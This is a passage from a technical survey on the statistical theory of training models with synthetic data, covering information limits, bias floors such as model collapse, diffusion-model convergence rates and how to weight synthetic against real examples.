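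Even the poor images from cDCGAN helped without standard augmentation, but they lowered accuracy in nearly every case when it was used. The one exception was ResNet-34 with 100,000 images, which rose from 94.59% to 94.83%. StyleGAN2-ADA's best gain for ResNet-50 dropped from 9.4 percentage points to 0.35 with standard augmentation. The table gives no run-to-run variation, so a difference that small may be noise. For both adversarial generators, a million images were worse than 300,000, as one would expect if the divergence term was becoming dominant.

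The diffusion model, by contrast, improved all three classifiers even with standard augmentation, and it cut ResNet-50's error from 5.31% to 2.26%.

Zheng and colleagues used standard augmentation as a stand-in for a large real sample, which is imperfect because n was 50,000 throughout. They also suggest that the diffusion model's total variation distance converges faster than that of adversarial networks. The experiment can't establish a rate with only one value of n, but it suggests that the diffusion model's distribution was closer to the real one where it mattered for classification.

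### The information limit

The diffusion model, EDM, was trained on the same 50,000 images as the classifier, so how could its output give the classifier any new information?

In a strict sense, a generator fitted to the real sample cannot add information about P, the distribution that the sample came from. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a sample cannot increase the information it carries about its source. The generator's random numbers don't change this, because they are unrelated to P. A model trained on the real sample and the generator's output is therefore a randomized function of the real sample, and some method that uses only the real sample can match its accuracy.

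*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which determines how precise any unbiased estimate of a parameter can be. A synthetic sample never contains more Fisher information than the real sample used to fit its generator. In the Gaussian example, m synthetic points alone carry as much information about the mean as nm/(n + m) real points, where n is the size of the real sample. With n = 100, a thousand synthetic points carry as much information as about 91 real ones, and no number of synthetic points carries more than the original 100. Adding synthetic points to the original sample provides no further information about the mean.

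According to the same paper, people who receive only the synthetic data need to know how many real examples the generator was fitted to. Someone who mistook those thousand synthetic points for real data would calculate an expected squared error of d/1,000 = 0.01, but the correct value is 0.11.

A fitted generator can still help by imposing assumptions that the classifier's own training lacks, since the usual training method may not extract everything the sample contains. Suppose that in the Gaussian example all ten coordinates of the true mean are equal, and the generator is built to produce only distributions with this property. Fitting it then means estimating one number from 1,000 measurements instead of ten numbers from 100 measurements each. Training on unlimited output from this generator gives an expected excess risk of 1/n = 0.01, compared with 0.10 for the average of the real data.

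The improvement comes entirely from the assumption, because averaging the ten coordinates of the real sample would give the same 0.01 without synthetic data. If the assumption is wrong, the excess risk becomes 0.01 plus the sum of the squared differences between the true coordinates and their average. The generator increases the excess risk overall once that sum exceeds 0.09.

Image generators plausibly work in a similar way. Their architecture and training make some kinds of images more likely than others, and if those kinds resemble natural photographs, the generator interpolates sensibly between its training images. Standard augmentation also relies on assumptions about images. Mirroring, for example, assumes that a mirrored cat is still a cat. This may be why the adversarial generators added so little once standard augmentation was in use, although the experiments didn't test this explanation.

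In *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026) measured such a gain in chemistry. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of molecular simulation, then used its output to estimate how an energy difference in the molecule fluctuates over time. The estimates were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.50 nanoseconds of real simulation. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data, while the error from real simulation kept falling. They explain the gain as a trade of variance for bias, in which the generator smooths out some of the sample's noise but adds a smaller error of its own. The range of 0.25 to 0.50 comes from four models that differed only in their random starting weights. All four learned from the same 0.1 nanoseconds, so another stretch of simulation might give a different gain.

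Information from outside the sample removes the limit. It can come from a generator pretrained on other data, or from a checker that uses outside knowledge to reject wrong examples. Huang and colleagues propose training one generator on several molecular systems and using it for a system that nobody has simulated, but they caution that its output could be wrong with high confidence if that system is unlike those it was trained on.

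### Sample splitting

The simplest way to restore independence is to split the real sample in two, fit the generator to one part, and train the model on the other part and the synthetic examples. Conditional on the first part, the generator is fixed and the real training examples are still independent draws from P. Every earlier result for a fixed generator then applies, with n replaced by the size of the second part.

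Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, use synthetic data to equalize the numbers of positive and negative examples in two groups of people. They study the difference between the groups' true positive rates, not excess risk, and bound how far it is from its value under perfectly balanced data. When the generators are fitted to the full sample, the bound shrinks as √(log n/n), apart from the generators' own error. No method can do better than 1/√n in general, so this rate is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

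The logarithm appears because the generator is fitted to the same real data. The proof must show that the average gradient of the loss on the real data is close to its expected value at the optimum for the mixture of real and synthetic data. This optimum depends on the same real examples, because the fitted generator determines the mixture. A standard inequality for averages is enough only for a parameter setting chosen in advance, so the proof must cover every setting at once, using a grid that becomes finer as n grows. The size of the grid produces the logarithm. If the real data are split, the optimum is fixed before the second part is used, and the logarithm disappears. The sizes of both parts must stay proportional to n.

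Splitting the real data in half improves the bound but usually makes the trained model less accurate, because it has less data to train on. At n = 10,000, splitting removes a factor of √(log n), or about 3, from the bound, while halving the training sample raises a 1/√n error by a factor of only about 1.4. But Ma and colleagues attribute the logarithm to the method of proof and not to synthetic augmentation itself, so removing it from the bound doesn't make the model more accurate.

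In the Gaussian example, suppose we fit the generator to 50 of the 100 real examples and use the other 50 for the estimate. The formula for an independent generator is now correct. With plain pooling, the excess risk is lowest at 50 synthetic examples, where it is 0.150, compared with 0.122 for the same number of synthetic examples without splitting and 0.100 with real data alone. Giving the two sources equal weight and generating unlimited synthetic data reduces the excess risk to 0.100, but no choice of weight or amount reduces it further.

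Training a second model with the roles of the two halves reversed, then averaging the two models, recovers part of what is lost by splitting the data. This requires fitting two generators and two models. In the example, with 50 synthetic examples for each model, the average has an excess risk of 0.125, the same as pooling 100 synthetic examples without a split. If the loss is convex in the averaged quantity, the excess risk of the average is at most the mean of the two models' excess risks, so a bound that holds for each model also holds for the average.

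Splitting the real data is least practical when there is little of it, which is also when people most want synthetic data. The rarest class in Kua and Song's skin-image dataset has 72 images, so an even split would leave 36 for the generator and 36 for the classifier.

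## When the bias vanishes as samples grow

More data usually reduces sampling error, but its effect on distribution bias depends on which data are added. Under plain pooling, extra synthetic examples from a fixed generator increase the bias, while extra real examples reduce it. Refitting the generator as the real sample grows also reduces the bias by moving G toward P, though often very slowly.

### Five limits

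The table shows how much bias remains in each limit. The last column is for the Gaussian mean example, where the squared distance between a fixed generator's mean and the real mean is δ² = 0.2.

| What grows | Synthetic weight, w | Bias in the limit | Reason | Gaussian example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m, with n and G fixed, under plain pooling | Rises to 1 | The bias floor of synthetic data alone | Real examples lose all influence | 0.2 |
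| n and m in fixed proportion, with G fixed | Constant | A smaller floor | Training approaches the optimum of the mixture, not of P | 0.05 at w = 0.5 |
| n, with m and G fixed, under plain pooling | Falls to zero as m/n | Zero | Real examples outnumber synthetic ones, although G never improves | 0 |
| n, with G improving as n grows | Any | Zero, at the generator's rate | G approaches P | 0, at the rate d/n |
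| n and m, with G fixed and w chosen to shrink | Falls to zero | Zero, along with the benefit | The objective approaches that of real data alone | 0 |

The effect of growing both samples in fixed proportion is easy to misjudge, because the estimate improves at first. In the Gaussian example, pooling 100 real and 100 synthetic examples is as accurate as using the real ones alone. With 10,000 of each, pooling gives an excess risk of 0.0505, compared with 0.001 for the real data alone.

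Both the harm and the benefit of a fixed number of synthetic examples fade as n grows. Adding 50 of them reduces the excess risk by 11% at n = 100, but by only 0.2% at n = 1,000. The benefit also fades when m is unlimited and w shrinks, because the sampling error is then (1 − w)²d/n, which approaches the d/n of real data alone.

If the bias goes to zero more slowly than the sampling error, it eventually becomes the larger of the two. With a fixed generator, w has to fall at least as fast as 1/√n to prevent this. The same rate applies to the Gaussian example, where the bias is w²δ² and the sampling error is of order 1/n, and to the general bound, where the bias is 2wD and the sampling error is of order 1/√n.

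A constant weight doesn't always leave a floor on the excess risk. The spam filter, for example, has no floor when w is below 1/3. In regression with squared loss, however, any shift in the optimum adds some risk.

### The floor in linear regression

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, calculated the floor for linear regression. In their model, real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, but the labels follow two different linear rules, each with added noise. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' labels for the same input, σ² the variance of the noise, d the number of features and N = n + m. For ordinary least squares on the pooled data, with uncorrelated features of equal variance and N larger than d, the excess risk is approximately

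w²c² + [σ² + w(1 − w)c²] × d/(N − d).

The floor, w²c², arises in the same way as w²δ² in the Gaussian example. The other term is the sampling error. Mixing raises this too, because labels drawn at random from two rules look like labels from a single rule with extra noise of variance w(1 − w)c².

Dohmatob and colleagues call the floor "strong model collapse" and warn that it can appear when only 1% of the training data is synthetic. This is correct as the sample size goes to infinity, but the floor at w = 0.01 is only c²/10,000. With 100 features and σ² = c² = 1, the sampling error takes about a million examples to fall to that floor, compared with about 600 to reach the floor at w = 0.5.

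Reweighting the two sources doesn't remove the floor unless the synthetic weight goes to zero. (The published formula for a separately chosen weight multiplies the floor by the squared synthetic share of the sample, m²/N². The objective it describes gives w²c² without that factor, but the conclusion is the same.)

Two experiments by Dohmatob and colleagues support this account to different degrees. In the first, they trained two-layer networks to recognize handwritten digits, with some of the labels produced by another network. The error levelled off as the data grew, except when the synthetic share was close to zero. In the second, they trained GPT-2 language models on short stories, some of them generated by a model of the same type. The synthetic stories slowed the improvement, but the researchers only expected a plateau and did not observe one.

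### Bias, variance, fluctuation and drift under SGD

The least-squares formula describes the exact minimum of the training objective. Large models instead learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the parameters a little after each example or small batch. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) study whether the floor remains under SGD. They use the same two linear rules and train on each pooled example once, in random order. The step size starts at γ and halves at regular intervals.

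The bound on the expected excess risk is, up to constants, the sum of four terms. The effective number of steps is N′ = N/log N. The effective dimension E is roughly the number of input directions whose variance is at least 1/(γN′), which is enough for SGD to learn them in N′ steps.

| Term | Size | Where it comes from | Limit at constant w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | What remains of the starting error, plus a part of order E/N′ | Training hasn't yet moved the parameters far enough from where they began | 0 |
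| Variance | σ²E/N′ | Noise in the labels | 0 |
| Fluctuation | wc²E/N′ | Real and synthetic examples pull the parameters in different directions | 0 |
| Drift | w² × the learned part of c² | The average pull is toward the mixture optimum | w²c² |

"Bias" here has its meaning from the theory of optimization, the effect of the starting point. The distribution bias is in the drift term.

Drift builds up during training. In a direction where the inputs vary a lot, the starting point soon has little effect, and SGD settles a fraction w of the way from the real rule to the synthetic one. In a direction where they vary little, SGD has hardly moved, so neither the real rule nor the mismatch has had much effect. As N grows, SGD settles in more directions, the error from the starting point shrinks, and the drift approaches its full size.

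The first three terms vanish if E grows more slowly than N′. Suppose the variance of the i-th direction falls as i^(−1.5), as in Li and Zou's simulations. E then grows as N′^(2/3), so E/N′ shrinks as N′^(−1/3), and reducing it by a factor of ten takes about a thousand times as much data. These slowly shrinking errors may therefore obscure the floor until N′ is very large.

An upper bound can level off even if the risk keeps falling, so Li and Zou also prove a lower bound with the same limit up to a constant factor. The lower bound keeps the starting error and the drift in a single squared term because they may partly cancel during training. Once the starting error is gone, it can no longer offset the drift. The same floor appears when training uses a constant step size and averages the parameters over all steps, so the step-size schedule doesn't cause it.

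In simulations with 5,000 features and up to 50,000 examples, when w was held constant, the excess risk levelled off at a value roughly proportional to w². Li and Zou report the same qualitative behaviour for a small image network on CIFAR-10 and for language models trained on Wikipedia text.

Larger models may have a higher floor. Li and Zou compress the inputs at random to p features, so p acts as the model size, and find a floor proportional to w²(1 − p^(1−b)). The exponent b, which is above 1, describes how quickly the mismatch fades across the less variable directions. A small model can't learn all of the mismatch because it can't represent all of it. With b = 2, the factor in brackets is 0.9 for ten parameters and 0.99 for a hundred, so most of the increase happens at small sizes. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models are usually harmed more, but their theory predicts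 that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

All of these theorems assume that the synthetic inputs are right and only the labels are wrong. This fits the common practice of having a model label real, unlabelled inputs. If only the inputs were wrong, the excess risk would have no floor here, for the reason given earlier for linear regression.

### Synthetic data first, real data second

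Li and Zou also show that the order of training can remove the floor on excess risk. If SGD processes all the synthetic examples before the real ones, the excess risk tends to zero even when n and m grow in fixed proportion. The synthetic examples then only set the starting point for training on real data, which gradually removes the mismatch, so the weight of the synthetic data in the final model effectively falls to zero.

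The synthetic benefit fades along with the mismatch. In a one-dimensional version with suitable step sizes, let a be the distance from the initial parameter to the real rule, δ the distance between the two rules, and σ_G² the variance of the synthetic label noise. Training on synthetic data first lowers the expected risk exactly when

δ² + σ_G²/m < a².

With a = 1 and σ_G² = 1, two synthetic examples are enough if δ = 0.5, and six if δ = 0.9. If δ is 1 or more, no number is enough. The gain or loss is proportional to the difference between the two sides times a factor that shrinks with every step on real data.

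In high dimensions, the sampling error in the two-stage bound depends only on n, so synthetic data don't reduce it. For large models, it also shrinks no faster than the starting error would with real data alone. A better starting point can therefore lower the bound by a constant factor but can't improve its rate.

### How fast a generator can improve

For a bounded loss, the bias shrinks at least as fast as the total variation distance (TV) between P and G, so the question is how quickly TV can shrink. The answer depends on how smooth the real density is, measured by a number s that is roughly how many derivatives it has. For densities with smoothness s in d dimensions, the best possible rate is

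n^(−s/(2s + d)).

A simple argument shows where this comes from. Divide the space into cells of width h and estimate the density in each one. Ignoring details finer than h causes an error of order h^s. There are about h^(−d) cells, and the noise in their estimated probabilities adds up to an error of order √(h^(−d)/n). Smaller cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2s + d)), which gives the rate above. (If s is above 1, the estimate within a cell has to be more refined than a constant.)

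The exponent is always below 1/2, so the TV distance shrinks more slowly than the usual sampling error. With s = 2 and d = 20, the rate is n^(−1/12), and halving the distance takes 2¹² = 4,096 times as much data. Ignoring constants, a million examples reduce the distance to about 0.32, and reaching 0.1 takes a trillion. So no generator can meet the previous section's threshold for a faster learning rate with stable algorithms on every density of this kind.

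This is a worst-case limit for when the form of P is unknown. If P belongs to a known family with a fixed number of parameters, TV can shrink much faster, at the rate 1/√n, as in the Gaussian examples.

### What is proved for diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an example by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. It must learn the score, which is the gradient of the log density and points toward more probable examples, at each noise level. Errors can come from inaccurate scores or from the steps themselves. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Minimax Optimality of the Probability Flow ODE for Diffusion Models* that most earlier theory bounded only the error from the steps and assumed accurate scores. Those results can't be used to determine how the bias depends on n.

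Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki (2023), in *Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, bounded both errors. They proved that a diffusion model with a neural network for the score reaches the best possible TV rate, apart from a power of log n. The proof assumes that

- the density lives on a cube and stays above a positive constant everywhere in it
- it is very smooth near the cube's boundary
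- training finds the network with the lowest score-matching loss, in a class whose size depends on n.

The positive lower limit on the density excludes distributions with empty space between clusters, and one might expect images of different classes to be distributed that way. The rate also includes a power of log n. For s = 2 and d = 20 the exponent is 2.9, which multiplies the rate by about 2,000 at a million examples. The resulting bound is in the hundreds. Since TV can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at that sample size, though it does show how the error eventually scales.

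Later papers have weakened the assumptions. Cai and Li need no lower limit on the density, only tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and a smoothness of at most 2. They study deterministic samplers, which are popular because they may need as few as ten steps. These samplers need accurate derivatives of the score as well as accurate scores, because TV can still be as high as 1 when only the scores are accurate on average. Cai and Li therefore construct a smooth score estimate from kernels (weighted averages over nearby training examples) and prove the best possible rate up to logarithms. Their guarantee doesn't cover trained networks. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) concludes that the statistical difficulty lies in estimating the score, and that sampling adds little error once the estimate is good enough.

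### Data with fewer effective dimensions

Images have thousands of pixels, so a convergence rate that depends on the number of pixels would be too slow to be useful. Several results replace the number of pixels with a smaller number. *Nonparametric estimation of a factorizable density using diffusion models* (2025) considers densities that are products of functions of a few variables each, and the rate in total variation distance then depends only on the number of variables in the largest factor. If a table's 20 columns interact in groups of at most three, halving that distance takes about 11 times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much.

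Other results assume that the data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface. A generator that misplaces this surface even slightly can be at a TV distance of 1 from the real distribution, so these results use Wasserstein distance, which limits the bias only for Lipschitz losses. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions*, allow different clusters to lie in different flat subspaces. They require no smoothness and allow any amount of empty space between clusters. If the largest subspace has k dimensions, with k at least 2, W₁ shrinks as n^(−1/k), up to logarithmic factors. They also use a kernel estimate of the score, which they describe as a device for the proof.

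*Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) obtains a similar rate for neural networks without requiring a flat or smooth surface, if the network and step sizes suit the problem. *Diffusion Model for Manifold Data* (2026) studies curved surfaces and finds that curvature also affects the rate.

| Distance and assumptions | Rate, ignoring logarithms | Data needed to halve it |
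|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling error, for comparison | n^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| TV, 20 dimensions, s = 2 | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 times |
| TV, the same, but with factors of at most three variables | n^(−2/7) | 11 times |
| W₁, 20 dimensions, s = 2 | n^(−1/8) | 256 times |
| W₁, four-dimensional subspaces, no smoothness | n^(−1/4) | 16 times |

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the role of dimension with images from an existing generator. They let either 10 or 100 of its 128 inputs vary, set the rest to zero, and trained diffusion models on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the resulting images. The models trained on the 10-dimensional images scored much better on a standard measure of image quality, and the gap widened slightly with more data. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for a particular rate, because the measure isn't a Wasserstein distance between images, and changing the number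 of inputs also changes how varied the images are.

A bound whose rate depends only on the low dimension can still have a very large constant. *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions* (2024) notes that an earlier bound has the best possible rate in n but contains the factor D^(s + k/2), where D is the number of pixel values and k is the dimension of the surface. For colour images of 28 by 28 pixels, with s = 2 and k = 10, that factor is about 4 × 10²³. Many other papers on low-dimensional data are about computing time and show that fewer sampling steps are enough once the scores are accurate. *Diffusion Models Adapt to Low-Dimensional Structure Under Flexible Coefficient Choices* (2026) treats the number of sampling steps separately from how much training data a model needs.

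### Why the bias in one task can shrink faster

TV also counts errors that don't affect the task. Suppose a generator picks a random training example and adds a little Gaussian noise. In 20 dimensions with s = 2, its TV can't shrink faster than n^(−1/12) in the worst case. But its mean always equals the average of the real sample, so for estimating a mean its bias is of order 1/n. (As the previous section showed, such a generator still adds no information about the mean.)

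The same effect is weaker for losses that change gradually. At the best cell width h, most of the generator's error is probability misplaced by a distance of about h, so W₁ is about h times TV. This gives a rate of n^(−(s + 1)/(2s + d)), which is the best possible for W₁ when d is at least 2. Oko and colleagues prove that diffusion models come arbitrarily close to this rate if they use separate networks for different noise levels. Score errors are hardest to avoid near the end of denoising, where they move the generated example the least.

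The bias can shrink faster when the loss is smooth, because it then depends on the square of the optimum's displacement. If the displacement shrinks in proportion to the total variation distance, as n^(−1/12), the bias shrinks as n^(−1/6). Halving the bias then takes 64 times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much.

In classification the bias can disappear abruptly. If a spam generator copies the spam share for each kind of email from the real sample, its TV typically falls only as 1/√n. But suppose the true spam share among one-link emails is 40%, and the filter chooses wrongly between its two best rules only if the generator's share is more than half. With 2,000 real emails, about 500 of which have one link, the chance of this is at most e^(−10), or 0.005%. The bias disappears this quickly only if the true share for each kind of email is well away from 50%. If the share were 49%, the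 same sample would often lead to the wrong rule.

### Pretraining on outside data

A generator pretrained on outside data can be accurate even when n is small, but more real data won't reduce part of its error unless someone updates the generator. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the generator learned its mean from 10,000 outside examples, drawn from a population whose mean lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from the real one. Its expected squared error is 0.01 + 10/10,000 = 0.011. The average of 100 real examples has an expected squared error of 0.1, about nine times as much. With more than about 900 real examples, the real average is more accurate. More outside data would shrink the 0.001 term but leave the 0.01.

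Huang and colleagues divide the error of an estimate from synthetic data into three parts: the noise of a finite synthetic sample, the variation between fitted generators, and the generator's systematic bias. Drawing more synthetic examples reduces only the first part. Pretraining can greatly reduce the variation between generators, but it may systematically bias them toward the outside population. Huang and colleagues leave open how the error that more synthetic examples can't remove depends on the amount of training data.

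Fine-tuning the pretrained generator on the real sample lets it again improve as n grows. It then only has to learn how P differs from the outside distribution, and that difference may be much simpler than P itself. If the two means in the example differ along a single known direction, fine-tuning has to estimate only one number. With 1,000 real examples, the expected error is about 0.002, compared with 0.010 for the real average. Fine-tuning along that direction would not remove any difference in other directions, however large n became.

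## Choosing how much synthetic data to use and how to weight it

Adding synthetic data to a fixed real sample requires choosing how many synthetic examples to generate and how much weight to give them. Pooling the data with equal weight on every example ties these choices together, because each extra synthetic example raises the total weight on synthetic data. Choosing the weight separately lowers the error in most cases and makes the number of synthetic examples matter much less.

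### Why the general bound can't set the amount

Under plain pooling, n + m equals n/(1 − w), so the general bound is twice

A√(1 − w) + Dw,

where A is the limit on sampling error for real data alone and D is the largest risk gap. This expression is concave in w, which leads to the all-or-nothing rule that Shidani and colleagues derived: no synthetic data if D exceeds A, and as much as possible otherwise.

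The rule can be badly wrong near the point where it switches. For the spam filter's five rules, D is 0.075, and A falls to that value at about 470 real emails (at 95% confidence). With 400 real emails, the bound is therefore lowest with unlimited synthetic emails, but adding them always leads to the wrong threshold rule, which real data alone would select only about 2% of the time.

Choosing w separately helps only partly. The expression becomes A√((1 − w)² + w²n/m) + Dw, which is convex in w and can have its minimum between 0 and 1. But its slope at w = 0 is D − A, so the best weight is still zero whenever D is at least A. With unlimited synthetic data, the expression is linear in w, so its minimum is again at w = 0 or w = 1. These limits remain because the bound treats the bias as proportional to w, even where it is proportional to w².

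### The best weight for the Gaussian mean

In the Gaussian example, d = 10, n = 100 and δ² = 0.2. With a separately chosen weight, the expected excess risk is

w²δ² + d[(1 − w)²/n + w²/m].

Jain and colleagues minimize this over w. The best weight is

w = (d/n)/(d/n + d/m + δ²).

The usual way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each in inverse proportion to its expected squared error. For m = 1,000, the average of the real data has an expected squared error of 0.10 and the average of the synthetic data has one of 0.21, so the synthetic average gets a weight of 0.10/0.31, or about 0.32.

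| Synthetic examples, m | Best weight | Excess risk at the best weight | Excess risk under plain pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.068 | 0.174 |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.200 |

At the best weight, extra synthetic examples never hurt, but their benefit soon levels off. The first 100 bring three quarters of the possible gain, and any number of them is worth at most d/δ² = 50 additional real examples. Someone who could collect 60 more real examples at reasonable cost would therefore do better to collect them than to rely on synthetic data.

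The weight on the synthetic data doesn't have to be exactly optimal. At m = 1,000, a weight of 0.2 gives an excess risk of 0.072 and a weight of 0.5 gives 0.078. Synthetic data reduce the excess risk at any weight below about 0.65, which is twice the optimal weight. Plain pooling does worse than real data alone here because it gives the synthetic data a weight of 0.91.

### Stein's paradox

The best weight is never zero, so at that weight synthetic data reduce the expected error however bad the generator is. If the synthetic mean were 10 units from the real one, the error would fall by only 0.1%. It seems odd that the error falls at all, because such a generator provides no useful information about the real mean.

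Jain and colleagues explain the benefit of giving synthetic data a small weight as a version of Stein's paradox. The sample average is the obvious estimate of a Gaussian's mean, but in three or more dimensions, moving it toward any fixed point by a suitable amount computed from the data lowers the expected squared error, wherever the true mean lies. Similarly, giving synthetic data weight w moves the estimate toward the synthetic mean. For small w, this reduces the variance roughly in proportion to w and adds a squared bias proportional to w², so a small enough weight always lowers the expected error.

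The formula for the best weight assumes that δ is known, which it never is in practice. Stein's result offers a way around this, since the distance between the real and synthetic averages contains information about δ. With unlimited synthetic data, the standard choice is

w = ((d − 2)/n)/(squared distance between the real average and the synthetic mean).

In the example, this rule gives an expected excess risk of 0.076, compared with 0.067 when δ is known and 0.100 with the real data alone. Not knowing δ therefore loses about a quarter of the possible reduction in excess risk. In one or two dimensions, no rule of this kind has a lower expected excess risk than the average of the real data for every possible δ.

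All of this requires the generator to be independent of the real sample. For the Gaussian generator fitted to the same 100 examples, the best weight for the synthetic data is zero.

### A scaling law for mixtures

Most models have no exact formula for the error, so Jain and colleagues propose an approximate one. Let E be the excess error of a model trained on the n real examples alone. Let S be the excess error, on real data, of a model trained on the m synthetic examples alone, and let S∞ be its limit as m grows. The law is

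excess error ≈ w²S∞ + [(1 − w)²E^(1/β) + w²(S − S∞)^(1/β)]^β.

The first term is the distribution bias and the second is the sampling error. The exponent β describes how quickly the error falls with more data. If E is proportional to n^(−β), then E^(1/β) is proportional to 1/n. The square bracket therefore adds the two sources as the effective sample size does in the general bound, and the outer power turns the sum back into an error. With β = 1, the law reproduces the Gaussian formula exactly.

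Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Train on real samples of several sizes and fit the curve a + b·n^(−β) to the test errors. The constant a estimates the lowest error that any amount of real data could reach.
2. Train on synthetic samples of several sizes, test on real data, and fit a curve of the same form. Its constant minus a is S∞.
3. Put E, S and S∞ into the law and find the weight that minimizes it.
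4. Repeat step 3 for other values of m to see how many synthetic examples are worth producing.

Suppose E = 0.10, S = 0.15 and S∞ = 0.12. With β = 1, the best weight is 0.40 and the predicted excess error is 0.06. With β = 0.5, the best weight is 0.39 and the predicted excess error is 0.08. In this case, misestimating β would barely affect the choice of weight but would considerably distort the expected benefit.

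Jain and colleagues prove bounds of this form for several models, including penalized estimation of many Gaussian means and an idealized version of smooth regression. For problems with a fixed number of parameters, the law holds with β = 1 over a range of weights that includes the best one. They also derive the exact error of ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) when the number of features grows in proportion to the amount of data. The law matches this error closely but not exactly.

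### Tests on text, images and survival data

The empirical tests checked the law's predictions across the whole range of w, averaging ten training runs for each mixture. Predicting the error across the full range is harder than predicting it at a single setting.

- **Text.** The real data were film reviews from IMDB, labelled positive or negative. The surrogate data were either Rotten Tomatoes film reviews or Goodreads book reviews. The models were logistic regression and a small neural network.
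- **Images.** CIFAR-10 was the real dataset and CIFAR-100 the surrogate, as described earlier.
- **Survival.** The task was to predict how long cancer patients live without their disease progressing, from the activity of 500 genes. Data from 3,580 female patients were the real sample and data from 3,640 male patients were the surrogate.

The law matched the measured errors well for most mixtures. With a well-chosen weight, training on the mixture generally gave lower error than training on either source alone, and the error kept falling as either sample grew. In the text experiment, adding surrogate data without weighting sometimes increased the error.

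In a simulated regression with 500 features, even surrogate data labelled by an unrelated rule reduced the error. This is Stein's paradox again and is not evidence that the surrogate labels were informative. The ordinary penalty, which pulls coefficients toward zero, was tiny (about 0.001). Because the true coefficients were closer to zero than to the surrogate coefficients, a well-tuned ordinary penalty would probably have reduced the error more than the surrogate data did.

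None of the surrogate datasets in the text, image and survival tests came from a generator. The tests are good evidence about mixing two independent sources, as the law assumes, but weaker evidence about synthetic data as people often produce it, with a fitted generator. The law can fail badly for such data. In the fitted Gaussian example with n = 100 and m = 1,000, E is 0.10, S is 0.11 and S∞ is 0.10. The law gives a best weight of 0.48 and predicts an excess risk of 0.052. The actual excess risk at that weight is 0.102, slightly worse than with no synthetic data. The prediction is wrong because the two sources' errors are correlated, which training on each source separately doesn't reveal.

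The law has other practical limits. It assumes that unlimited real data would bring the model to the Bayes error, although Jain and colleagues suggest an extra term for models too small to reach it. It also uses one exponent for both sources, but their experiments often found two different ones. They used the exponent for real data, which worked reasonably well. Fitting a curve to the real data also requires training at several values of n, which is hard with only 100 real examples.

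### Synthetic data as a regularizer

With unlimited synthetic data, the training objective is (1 − w) times the average real loss plus w times R_G. The R_G term acts as a regularizer, meaning that it discourages some models regardless of how well they fit the sample. It pulls the model toward whichever model does best on G, much as ridge regression pulls a model toward zero.

Shidani and colleagues use this idea to get a bound with a minimum in the middle. They start with kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted sum of similarity functions, one centred on each training input. Their version minimizes

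(average squared error on real data) + λ × (squared distance between f and g),

where g is the generator's labelling function. The penalty strength λ is w/(1 − w), which under plain pooling is simply m/n. For a given λ, the expected error is at most of the order of

(Q + σ²)/(nλ²) + λ^(2 − 1/(4r)) × Q.

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, Q measures how far g is from the true function, and r describes how strongly the kernel favours smooth functions. Q gives most weight to differences that vary rapidly between nearby inputs. A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second, so the bound is U-shaped in λ. If the generator is perfect, Q is zero and the bound keeps falling as λ grows.

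The minimum is at

λ ≈ [(Q + σ²)/(nQ)]^(4r/(16r − 1)),

up to a constant. (The published exponent has 16r + 1 in the denominator, but differentiating the bound gives 16r − 1.) The best number of synthetic examples is λn. For large r it grows as about n^(3/4), so sixteen times as much real data calls for eight times as much synthetic data, and the ratio of synthetic to real examples halves. Noisier real labels call for more synthetic data, and a worse generator calls for less.

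In a simulation with 15 real points, the error curve was U-shaped and the theoretical λ was close to the best value. With a perfect generator, the error did not rise again after falling.

The derivation has two weaknesses that matter when using the formula. It ignores the sampling error of the synthetic data. It also measures the distance between f and g in the kernel's norm, whereas training on synthetic data would penalize the average squared difference in predictions. The two measures are equivalent if the kernel's eigenvalues stay above a positive constant, but the bound assumes that they shrink to zero.

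The bound also becomes infinite as λ approaches zero, so it can't be used to compare a mixture with real data alone. A fairer comparison is with g = 0, which turns the method into ordinary kernel ridge regression. By this bound, synthetic data help only if g is closer to the true function than zero is. A good generator should easily satisfy this condition, but an improvement from adding synthetic data to an unregularized model doesn't show that the generator satisfies it.

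### A bound for general models

Shidani and colleagues also prove a result for models other than kernel regression. It uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, W₂, which is like W₁ except that it averages squared distances and takes the square root of the result. Let R* be the lowest real risk in the model class and k the intrinsic dimension of the real data. Leaving out constants, the expected real risk of the trained model is at most of the order of

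R* + wW₂ + (1 − w)[R*/w + 1/(wn) + W₂]^(2/(k + 2)).

The last term comes from uniform stability. Changing one real example doesn't change the synthetic part of the objective, so a larger w makes the trained model less sensitive to its real sample. The theorem requires Lipschitz models whose predictions differ by a bounded amount, and a loss that is smooth and strongly convex in the prediction. It also requires R* and W₂ to be small and n to be large. Because a constant may multiply R*, the theorem bounds risk rather than excess risk.

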